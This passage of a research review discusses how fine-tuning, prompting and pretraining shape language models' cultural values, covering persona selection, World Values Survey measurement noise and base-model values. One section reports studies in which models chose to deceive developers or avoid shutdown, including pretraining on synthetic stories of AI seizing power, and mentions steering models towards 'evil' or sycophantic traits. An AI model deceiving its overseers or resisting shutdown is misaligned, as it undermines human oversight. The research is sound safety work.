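|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A answers "justifiable" | 70% | 70% | 32.5% |
| B answers "justifiable" | 20% | 20% | 20% |
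| Default | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| When prompted to play A | about 70% | about 70% | about 32.5% |

The two tuned models give identical default answers, so a survey of defaults can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only when someone explicitly asks for A. The survey also can't rule out a mixture of the two changes, because a weight of 0.5 and a rate of 40 percent for A produce the same 30 percent.

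Selection is also more limited than rewriting. Whatever weights the team sets, the default stays between 20 and 70 percent because it is a weighted average of the two personas' rates. If the population's figure were 10 percent, selection alone could not reach it, but rewriting could, by cutting A's rate to 7.5 percent. Selection may likewise fail to match the opinions of a country that barely appear in the pretraining text.

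A government probably wants new defaults in a model that can still portray foreigners accurately, and selection would provide this. If rewriting instead changed every persona, an Indonesian model would give Indonesian answers even when a student asked how a Swede would see the matter.

The example is simpler than any real model because it takes the list of personas as given. The original 60 percent could equally come from two personas, one that always answers "justifiable", with a weight of 0.6, and one that never does. With those two personas, the model can reach any target by selection. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) work with mixtures of this kind and prove that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can bring out any component that keeps some weight. The same model can be divided into components in many ways,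 so a claim that fine-tuning "selected" or "rewrote" values only makes sense relative to a set of prompts that researchers fix beforehand, such as "answer as an American" and "answer as an Indonesian". If the answers to those prompts stay the same while the default answer changes, the change counts as selection.

Even then, answers to persona prompts are unlikely to stay exactly the same. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares seven pairs of models from successive training stages on 57 persona attributes. Training could make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. In six of the seven pairs, separate adjustments for each attribute and task predicted the effects on new questions better than a single adjustment for all of them. These uneven changes could come from the answer rates or from how a description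 calls up a persona, and the formula alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Five tests

In the forum discussion of *The persona selection model*, one reader objected that the paper could have explained the opposite results just as easily. If models trained to write insecure code had not turned malicious in other conversations, the reader argued, one could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. One author disagreed, because the training code looked deliberately harmful. But the reader's request for predictions made in advance is reasonable, and the three accounts do make different predictions about cultural values.

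| Test | Selection | Rewriting | Format-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a small dose of training enough? | Yes, if a suitable persona exists | Usually not, especially across many topics | Yes, for the trained format |
| Can a prompt take the untuned model to the same place? | Yes | Not in general | In the trained format, and a prompt may also change conversation |
| Does the change transfer to other formats? | Yes, wherever the model plays the same persona | Yes | No |
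| Can a prompt bring the old values back? | Yes, fully | No, or only partly | They never left the other formats |
| Does the model relearn the old values unusually fast? | Yes | No | Yes in the trained format; elsewhere there is nothing to relearn |

In the invented example, B is about 2.7 times as likely as A to answer "not justifiable". By Bayes' rule, three such answers reduce the odds of A by a factor of 19, and A's weight falls from 0.8 to about 0.17, which would be enough to pass the target. Real training moves in small steps and needs far more than three examples, but the same reasoning applies. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) shows in simplified mathematical models that a few informative examples can suffice if the learner already has the right rule among a small set of candidates. If a learner instead has to see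 n separate things at least once, it needs roughly n log n random examples. For 50 unrelated moral topics, that is about 225 examples to see each topic at least once.

Donoway and colleagues studied abilities, so applying their work to values is an extrapolation. In their models, as in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, learners pick up the format first. A rapid early improvement on survey questions may therefore mean only that the model has learned to reply with a single number. A small amount of data could also change one isolated opinion. The test is most useful when the prediction fails, because selection would not easily explain a need for large amounts of data on every topic.

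**Prompt.** If training only changes the weights, a good prompt should be able to do the same. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide a formula for this. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample answers from a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and also steered it by adding a vector to its internal activations. The log odds that the model plays the persona follow

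log odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α),

where b is the starting point, m the strength of the steering and N the number of examples. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. On the selection account, fine-tuning is a third way to move the same odds, by changing b.

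The close fit supports selection less strongly than it appears to. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a model playing the persona always gives the persona's answer, so their formula can't represent a change in how often it does. A prompt can also fail because nobody has found the wording that elicits the right persona, even though the model has it.

Testing for **transfer** isolates the format-bound account. A team that trains a model on multiple-choice questions about divorce also has to check how the model responds to an unhappy spouse who writes three paragraphs. Donoway and colleagues point out that a rule that improves predictions by Δ on a share π of all inputs improves them by only π·Δ on average. If only the survey answers have changed, and one user in a thousand asks a survey question, even a perfect match with the national survey makes almost no difference to what users see.

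If fine-tuning changes a model's answers only in the format it was trained on, that wouldn't show whether the model plays a different persona whenever it sees numbered options or its usual persona has learned new answers to them.

The worked example separates selection from rewriting by asking for A explicitly, but the result of a single prompt can be misleading. Suppose a prompt multiplies the odds of A by 16. Before fine-tuning, it raises the share of "justifiable" answers to 69 percent. After selection has cut A's weight to 0.2, the same prompt raises the share to only 60 percent, even though A's values are intact. Researchers should therefore strengthen the prompt step by step until the share levels off, which happens near 70 percent under selection and near 32.5 percent under rewriting.

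The wording of the prompt also matters, because a prompt that explains that Americans mostly accept divorce gives the model the answer, while "answer as an American" does not. But a model may be able to describe a persona's values without acting on them. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, found that some characters represented their personas accurately in interviews but made the same decisions as the model did without a persona. One character, who was supposed to place her own supremacy above any moral restraint, backed down at the same point as the model did without her persona. A test that only asks the old persona for its opinions could miss this, so the test should also include situations in which the persona has to give advice or make a choice.

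**Relearning.** "Unusually fast" needs a comparison. One can train the tuned model on its old answers, train a similar model that never gave those answers on the same data, and compare how much each has to learn. Donoway and colleagues' measure suits this purpose. For n examples it is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L,

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The result is roughly the amount of general information that training has written into the model. It depends on the training settings, so both models need the same ones. If the tuned model needs much less information than the other to reach the same answers, something of the old values had survived.

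A model may relearn its old values quickly even if no persona survived fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, especially with LoRA, may change a model's weights only slightly, so further training can quickly undo even a real change in A's answer rate. Fast relearning is good evidence for selection only if a prompt can also bring back the old values without training.

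## How are a model's cultural values measured, and how reliable is the result?

Each of the five tests compares a model's answers under two conditions, which works only if the answers stay roughly the same when nothing relevant has changed. Most researchers give the model questions from surveys of people, usually the World Values Survey (WVS), a long-running international survey of social, moral and political values. Its seventh wave put 290 common questions to 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories between 2017 and 2022 (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024, *WORLDVALUESBENCH*). *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) notes that some scholars doubt whether people's answers from different countries are fully comparable.

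### The map and the question sets

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a map with two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The axis from survival to self-expression values measures how free people are from family obligations when they plan their lives. IFFS's *Inglehart’s values* groups the map's ten questions by axis.

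| Axis | Topics of the questions |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, qualities children should learn |
| Survival to self-expression | Happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, goals for the country |

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map. They standardised the human answers and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of answers that capture the most variation. They then rescaled the two main components, PC1 and PC2, to get a country's coordinates:

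x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38 (self-expression)

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01 (secular-rational)

Researchers score a model's survey answers with the same weights they use for people's answers. Tao and colleagues told each of five models "You are an average human being" or something similar, and averaged the results over ten such wordings for all but the oldest model. All five models were closest on the cultural map to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

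The map describes countries much better than individuals. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart as saying that the two axes explain 71 percent of the variation between societies. In Tao and colleagues' data on individuals, the axes explained 39 percent. Two models could therefore have the same position on the map and still differ in many of their values.

Some of the ten questions also make little sense for a language model, such as whether it has signed a petition or how happy it is. For this reason, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) leaves questions about life satisfaction and health out of its own set of 101.

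*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a much broader dataset with 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The paper compares the probability a model gives each answer with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the Anthropic model tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

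Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 scores as badly as one that always answers 10. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order into account.

### A small example

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of scale points by which one has to move the model's answers to turn them into the population's. On a scale with whole-number steps it is

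W = Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|,

where F(k) is the share of answers at or below k and the sum runs over the scale. The dispersion ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the population's.

Suppose a survey asks how justifiable divorce is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and half the population answers 3 and half answers 7. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. The table compares three invented models with this population.

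| Model | Its answers | Average | Wasserstein distance | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | half 4, half 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | half 5, half 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Model A matches the national average exactly with an answer that nobody in the country gave. Model C is just as far from the population by the Wasserstein distance, because it reproduces the disagreement but at the wrong points on the scale. Many studies rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1, which turns a distance of 2 into 0.22. A study that reports only averages would rank A equal to B and above C. None of these figures would reveal a model that matched the distribution but gave devout people the answers of secular people, a possibility that *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) points out.

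Real models can behave like A. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gave models descriptions of WVS respondents and asked for each person's answers. One question was whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. GPT-4o answered 1, "never", for every respondent, so its dispersion ratio was 0. Kenyans' own answers averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. Counting exact matches hides the model's lack of variation, because 1 was also the most common human answer. Across the paper's six test questions, GPT-4o matched 52.8 percent of respondents' answers, and choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 52.6 percent.

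Whether losing the spread of human answers is a fault depends on the model's purpose. A ministry would presumably want a chatbot that never excuses wife-beating, and a model's default position on a value is in any case a single stance, not a distribution of opinions. The spread matters once someone claims that a model represents Indonesians, because a model that gives every Indonesian the same opinion has learned a stereotype. A low ratio can also result from how researchers ask the questions. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), models reproduced the spread fairly well when asked to state the whole distribution of answers, but the spread could vanish when they answered as one person at a time.

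### How much of the answer is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, and measured how far the answers moved for irrelevant reasons. They put the ten questions to each model under 30 prompts, made up of ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one demanded a direct and decisive answer. They also repeated one prompt with ten random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choice of words. For model m and question q, the noise-to-signal ratio is

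NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed and σ_prompt are the standard deviations of the answers across seeds and across prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. For Mistral-7B on the importance of God, these were 2.26, 3.74 and 1.90, which gives a ratio of 3.16.

Refusals made three of the 120 model-question pairs unusable. Noise exceeded the signal in 49 of the remaining 117 (42 percent) and was more than twice as large in 14. The median ratio of noise to signal was 0.87. Answers were least reliable on abortion and most reliable on the qualities children should learn. A larger model was not necessarily more consistent. Noise exceeded the signal on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked fairly consistent overall, but on homosexuality it changed its answer in 25 of 29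 rewordings. Its seed noise counts as zero only because Anthropic's interface offers no seed to vary.

Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the cultural map, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. Both friendly and combative tones tended to push models towards self-expression and secular values. Averaging over many wordings would not remove this shift if they all shared a tone.

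The ratio's "cultural signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. If 12 models have similar values, the signal is small and the ratio is high, even if those values are all far from Jordan's. A ratio above 1 means that a single answer can't reliably distinguish a model from the others. The formula is deliberately strict because it adds the two kinds of noise directly. On happiness, GPT-4o's were 0.32 and 0.38 against a signal of 0.59, which gives a ratio of 1.19. Treating them as independent and taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give 0.84, which is below the limit.

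### Is the Western lean real?

Nguyen and Ahmad could place 10 of the 12 models, and under the neutral prompts all 10 fell in the self-expressive half of the map. Their average position was 0.39 units from the reference point the study took from Tao and colleagues. Their positions varied much more on the other axis, from −1.72, well on the traditional side, to 3.96, above every country on the map.

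Nguyen and Ahmad think the lean toward self-expression reflects the instrument, ten English questions reduced to two dimensions, more than the training data. They point to three Qwen models that were trained on a great deal of Chinese text and still fell in the self-expressive half. AceGPT-7B, a model trained further on Arabic text, refused to answer the question on national pride, so it had no position. When they used the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, as an illustration, the model landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries and not near any Arab country.

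Random noise can't explain the lean. If each model were equally likely to fall in either half, all ten would land on the self-expressive side about once in 1,000 tries. The features that Nguyen and Ahmad name don't explain all of it either. Durmus and colleagues used different questions and no map, and their model's answers were still closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not make the answers closest to those of people who speak those languages. Wedgwood and colleagues found much the same with four newer models and seven languages. Asking in the local language moved the answers between 0.012 closer to local respondents and 0.034 further away, on a scale from 0 to 1.

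All these studies use survey questions with fixed options, so the format could affect all their results. On the map, a model also gains points for self-expression by politely reporting that it is happy and trusts people, though these answers express no moral view. Moral stances clearly contribute to this score too, since GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B answered 10, "always justifiable", every time they gave a usable answer on homosexuality. Another problem with the map is that a prompt asking for the answers of an average human being measures the model's idea of humanity, which may differ from its default values.

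The evidence therefore supports the claim that models' survey answers generally lean towards self-expression, at least as a working assumption, but not that a given model resembles Finland more than New Zealand. If a national team reports that fine-tuning moved its model one unit towards Indonesia, the team has to show that a friendlier prompt would not have moved the model as far.

### Three assumptions that often fail

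Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such surveys on five leading models of the time. To test stability, they reversed the order of the answer options in 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, or had the model reply with the option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also had models compare job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the models' preferences considerably, as did telling the model it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

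Extrapolability is the assumption that a model which agrees with a culture on some issues will agree with it on others. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on a few of six cultural dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those formed using all six. With few dimensions, the match was barely better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem lies in the inference and isn't specific to language models. A team that tunes a model to match a culture's views on the family can't assume that the model will also match its views on authority.

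To test steerability, the models were prompted to answer as people from 15 countries. Their answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another, or 1.94 times with automatically optimised prompts. This measure is somewhat harsh because it compares a model's single answers with national averages, and most citizens would also be some way from their country's average.

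In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They reproduced such a ranking on a four-point scale with no middle option. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Post-training may have taught the model to choose the neutral option whenever there is one, so this result doesn't prove that it is impartial. Either way, whether the model appeared biased depended on the scale the researchers chose.

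### What a sound study needs

A study of values has to rule out both that the model was playing a role the prompt gave it and that the way the question was asked produced the answer. Varying the prompt helps with both. Researchers should choose several wordings, tones and option orders in advance, and Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan before the experiment, as many social scientists do. Rewording a question for convenience is risky. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" to get around a refusal, and the median noise ratio for that question was 1.45. It fell to 0.95 with the survey's own wording.

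Researchers can separate a model's values from a role it is playing by comparing its answers under the four framings that Wedgwood and colleagues used. They asked each question with no country named, then said that the user came from a certain country, then told the model to answer as a person from that country, and finally asked it to predict such a person's answer. Only the first framing comes close to measuring the model's default values, and a correct prediction in the last shows only knowledge of how people in that country answer.

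The transfer test needs open-ended tasks as well as survey questions, and existing research doesn't settle how closely answers in the two formats agree. *GYROval* (2026) describes one study in which models' choices looked close to random after correction for option order, another in which cultural alignment grew stronger without fixed options, and a third in which answers were fairly consistent across formats.

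Fine-tuning studies also need a control model, because any training on surveys may make a model more likely to reply with a bare number or less likely to hedge. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models to give low ratings to statements expressing one value, such as security. They trained a control on the same survey prompts with the model's original ratings. The control shares the general effects of survey training, so the difference between the two models is mostly due to the new ratings.

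Finally, refusals should be reported for each question. Llama 3.1 8B gave Nguyen and Ahmad no usable answer under any of the 30 prompts on homosexuality or abortion, which are among the questions on which countries differ most. If refusals were counted as a consistent answer, the model would look perfectly reliable on these questions. Excluding refusals can also distort comparisons. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked for predictions, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved towards the human answers by 0.075 and GPT-5.4 by 0.073, but Gemini had given usable answers to only 79 percent of the questions and GPT-5.4 to 97 percent. If local fine-tuning leads a model to answer questions it used to refuse, its average can move towards the national one even if its earlier answers stay the same.

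## What values does a base model carry before post-training?

A base model has no fixed speaker, so its answers to a values survey depend on what kind of text the questions seem to come from. Asked whether divorce is ever justifiable, it is likely to answer as a preacher after a few verses of scripture, and as a forum user after a username and a timestamp. Even without such cues, the prompt still suggests a speaker, because a bare list of numbered options resembles some documents more than others. On the selection account, fine-tuning can only select among these speakers.

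### The range of views and the most frequent one

In the persona formula given earlier, the answer rates of the speakers a base model can imitate determine the range of views it can produce, and the formula's weights determine which view it produces most often.

Researchers estimate the range of views a model can express by varying the speaker in the prompt. They can introduce a Jakarta grandmother or a Swedish lawyer, sample many continuations for each, and record the stances that appear. They find the most frequent view by keeping the prompt fixed and either sampling repeatedly or reading the probability the model assigns to each answer. Reading the probabilities is better for detecting rare views, because an answer with a probability of 1 percent has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 samples.

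A base model also gives probability to words that don't answer the question. Suppose "yes" gets 3 percent and "no" gets 2 percent, while the remaining 95 percent goes to words that would start a new question or change the subject. Dividing each answer's probability by their sum gives 60 percent "yes" and 40 percent "no". A model that gave "yes" 57 percent and "no" 38 percent would get the same score, although it would answer 95 percent of the time and the first model only 5 percent. A study of base models should therefore report the combined probability of the answers before rescaling.

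A base model is more likely to answer a question if the prompt looks like a document in which an answer comes next. Ziaei gave the base version of Llama 3.1 70B the survey as plain text to complete, and found that the answers were widely spread. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the last stage of their base models' training so that the models would know the format, then told the models to answer as an AI assistant. They measured the behaviour a base model predicts for one named character, which is a much clearer question than what the model itself values.

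### What a neutral score means

Early comparisons of base and tuned models concerned American opinion and politics. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) studied nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models. It compared each model's distribution of answers with that of American survey respondents, which suits a base model better than using a single answer. In 2024 David Rozado gave political orientation tests to both base and tuned models. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), he found that most conversational models leaned left, while their base versions were comparatively neutral. The paper infers that post-training plays a decisive part in the worldview a model expresses.

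A neutral score alone is weak support for that inference. Suppose a test has 60 statements, and agreeing earns a point to the left on half of them and a point to the right on the other half, with the points reversed for disagreeing. A thoughtful moderate scores about 0. A model that agrees with everything scores exactly 0, and one that answers at random scores 0 on average, give or take about 8 points. A model that answers as a socialist half the time and as a conservative the other half also averages 0. Lake and colleagues' results make this last case plausible, because the base Llama 2 they tested usually took a side on disputed questions but often switched sides between attempts.

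Researchers could tell these cases apart by also testing a paraphrase and the opposite of each statement. The agreeable model would endorse both a statement and its opposite, and the random one would show no relation between its answers to two wordings. The model with two speakers would be consistent within one long completion but not across completions. Without such checks, a neutral score shows only that a base model has no consistent lean, not that it holds moderate opinions or that post-training had no existing values to draw on.

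### Tuning pushes model families in different directions

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that post-training does not always push models towards the same values, which makes it harder for a national team to predict what it would inherit. They wrote social situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference, such as whether to wait for the host at an Indian dinner or start while the food is hot. They varied the people's countries, ages and genders to produce 318,720 versions. In each, the model chose between following the custom and allowing the preference, with the options in random order.

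Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to allow the preference and Qwen3 4B slightly more likely to. It made DeepSeek 7B, and especially Mistral 7B, more likely to follow the custom. Qwen and DeepSeek moved in opposite directions although both come from Chinese developers, so the developer's country doesn't predict the direction.

The Qwen result also shows that a base model's answers need not be random. A model choosing at random between shuffled options would have allowed the preference about half the time. The tuned Qwen allowed it in at most 20 percent of cases under any of the study's main prompts, and tuning had raised that rate, so the base version must have favoured the custom even more strongly.

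Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the developers describe their tuning. Meta says it tuned Llama for helpfulness and safety, which might teach a model to respect what a user wants, while Mistral presents its tuned model mainly as a demonstration that the base can be fine-tuned. The researchers treat this link as a correlation because the descriptions leave out most of the training data. The effect also varied with the setup. Tuned Llama allowed the preference in 34 percent of cases in one set of situations, 45 percent in another, and 74 percent in a separate test of demographic prompts.

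Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared many more models, 106 in all. They put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to each model in 625 invented situations, or about 150,000 queries per model. They then converted the answers into scores on the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, among them tradition, security and self-direction. A model's score on a question is

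s = Σ P(a) · φ(a),

where P(a) is the probability it gives to answer a, and φ(a) is that answer's position on a scale from 0 to 1. A question about the importance of friends has four answers, worth 1, 0.66, 0.33 and 0. A base model that gives each of them 25 percent scores about 0.5, and so does a model that is torn only between the two middle answers. The formula therefore pulls undecided models towards the middle, and part of any shift after tuning may come from the model becoming more decided.

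The team projected the ten scores onto a two-dimensional map and measured each model's distance and angle from the average of the survey's human respondents. The table shows some of the base models and their tuned versions.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Angle, base | Angle, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0 | 3.8 | 10° | 11° |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3 | 4.9 | 7° | 7° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 7.7 | 6° | 13° |
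| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.9 | 6.2 | 17° | 83° |
| Qwen 7B | 5.4 | 5.5 | 21° | 17° |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7.1 | 6.6 | 24° | 4° |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.4 | 9° | 64° |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.6 | 1.8 | 19° | 26° |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning moved later generations of models more than earlier ones. In the Qwen family, the average change in distance was 0.5 for the first generation, 1.9 and 1.8 for the next two, and 4.7 for Qwen3. In the Llama family, it rose from 0.2 for Llama 2 to 6.0 for Llama 3.1, then fell to 1.4 for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 changed more in angle, by over 60 degrees.

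These changes in distance have no sign, so they can't show whether tuning made a model more like people. Across the 24 pairs in the two families, the distances before and after tuning show that 11 models moved closer to the human average and 13 moved further away. The paper describes Qwen's tuning as moving almost directly towards people, but half of the 18 Qwen pairs ended up further away.

A change in distance can also hide most of a movement. Qwen2.5 7B's distance changed by only 0.4, but if both angles are measured from the same line and on the same side, the model moved by

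√(4.07² + 4.45² − 2 · 4.07 · 4.45 · cos 55.5°) ≈ 4.0.

The map adds uncertainty because its projection method (UMAP) mainly keeps similar profiles close together and doesn't reliably preserve long distances. The numbers are good evidence that tuning often changes a model's survey profile considerably and that the direction varies, but not that one model's values changed exactly three times as much as another's. A survey of default answers also can't show whether tuning selected values the base model already had or rewrote them.

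### Character traits form early in pretraining

Researchers can also study characters through a model's internal state, without relying on survey answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints, or saved stages, in the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open American model. A base model doesn't reliably obey instructions to be evil, so the researchers described a person called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. They did the same with a harmless Alex. They used twenty situations in five wordings to get 100 continuations for each trait, and another model removed those that were incoherent or didn't show the trait.

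The persona vector is the difference between the average internal activations in the two sets of continuations:

v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite).

To steer a model, the researchers add this direction to its activations h while it writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

Here μ is the typical length of the activations in the model being steered and c sets the steering strength, so the same c shifts activations by the same proportion of their typical length at every checkpoint.

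Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent sentences. Vectors from these early checkpoints still brought out the traits in the finished assistant, although later ones generally worked better. The researchers conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly a trait shows but doesn't create it. SFT suppressed only impoliteness, while the model became harder to push towards evil and sycophancy after DPO.

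Yet the directions changed during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, while unrelated directions in such a large space would be near 0. The evil Alex also became more sadistic in early training, which suggests that a model can keep a recognisable character while changing what that character does.

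The results broadly held for Apertus 8B, the Swiss multilingual model, except that evil vectors from before its 13-trillionth token had almost no effect on the tuned version. Timing also varied between traits. Evil, which is common online and simple to portray, reached its full strength in OLMo-3 after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. If cultural outlooks follow the same pattern, a model will learn to portray a stereotypical American conservative long before it learns how Javanese families argue about inheritance, which it may never learn well. The study did not test this, and people in any country would recognise all four of the traits it examined.

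### Changing what the model reads

Stronger evidence comes from changing the pretraining text, giving every model the same post-training, and seeing which differences remain. Tice and colleagues did this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, another on the same text with most discussions of AI removed, and two on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents. For one of these two, the synthetic documents showed AI systems deceiving people or seizing power, and for the other, they showed AI systems behaving well when they had similar opportunities to misbehave.

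The researchers then gave the models dilemmas with one acceptable choice and one misaligned choice, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. Some dilemmas were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article dilemmas, but the team wrote none for the textbook dilemmas. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

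| Pretraining text | Dilemmas from articles | Dilemmas from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option in 34 percent of the article dilemmas, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. A fairly large post-training run therefore did not remove the difference left by pretraining. But the model trained on text about misbehaving AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that post-training can correct a bad behaviour more easily when the model has already learned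 to recognise it, so a base model's values don't simply carry over through post-training.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tried to put the desired character into the training text. The researchers wrote a constitution, a set of principles for the assistant, and had another model comment on about 51 million web documents in the first person from the standpoint of those principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only about 0.55 percent of the training text. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained with the comments from the start of its 500 billion tokens, a second was given them only in the final stage, called midtraining, and an ordinary model was trained without them. All three then received SFT on the same 300,000 conversations, written in the same character's voice.

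The model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the midtraining model. When ranking 16 values, it put truthfulness and justice at the top, while the other two put learning and creativity there. With a smaller model and 100 billion tokens, the reductions in risky choices had been only about 2 and 4 points, respectively. For resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, midtraining worked at least as well as training on the comments from the start.

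Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of every model, but those trained on the comments from the start still showed them more strongly than the others. The paper concludes that post-training can't give a model values it did not learn in pretraining. This goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment shows only that one fairly small SFT stage, without preference optimisation, did not remove the difference between the models.

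### Is continued pretraining too late?

Tice and colleagues found that text added late in training keeps most of its effect, which matters to a national team that starts from a foreign model. When they added the documents on well-behaved AI throughout training, the post-trained model chose misaligned options 13.2 percent of the time. When they instead trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic, the figure was 15.2 percent. GoTo's further pretraining used 65 times as many tokens. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, however, adding comments only in midtraining did not change the model's value priorities.

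The two projects trained on similar amounts of text, so scale probably doesn't explain the disagreement, but the kind of text may. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each article dilemma, showing an AI in a similar situation making the right choice. The comments on web pages stated principles, and the test dilemmas were new. Late training may be enough to teach a model what a character does in situations the text depicts, while a general change in priorities may need more time or more varied contexts. No experiment has compared the two kinds of text directly.

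Neither project tested national values, and their safety results are limited evidence about culture. The basic mechanism could well carry over, since a model that reads many accounts of how Indonesians advise their children should learn what to expect from an Indonesian parent. But each safety dilemma had one approved answer, whereas Indonesians disagree about divorce. The good behaviour also spread to textbook dilemmas that no document covered. Cultural values may not spread so easily, because Khan and colleagues found that even among people, knowing a country's position on a few cultural dimensions hardly helps to predict its position on the rest.

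Post-training also has to turn a local character in the base model into the assistant. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the character made better choices in the dilemmas only when the post-training conversations matched the way it had spoken in pretraining. Training on ordinary answers to the same prompts removed most of the advantage. A company that trains a foreign model on billions of tokens of Indonesian newspapers and then on translated American instruction data could get a model that can write as an Indonesian columnist but doesn't draw on that columnist's views when giving advice.

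## How far can prompting and steering move a model towards a country's values?

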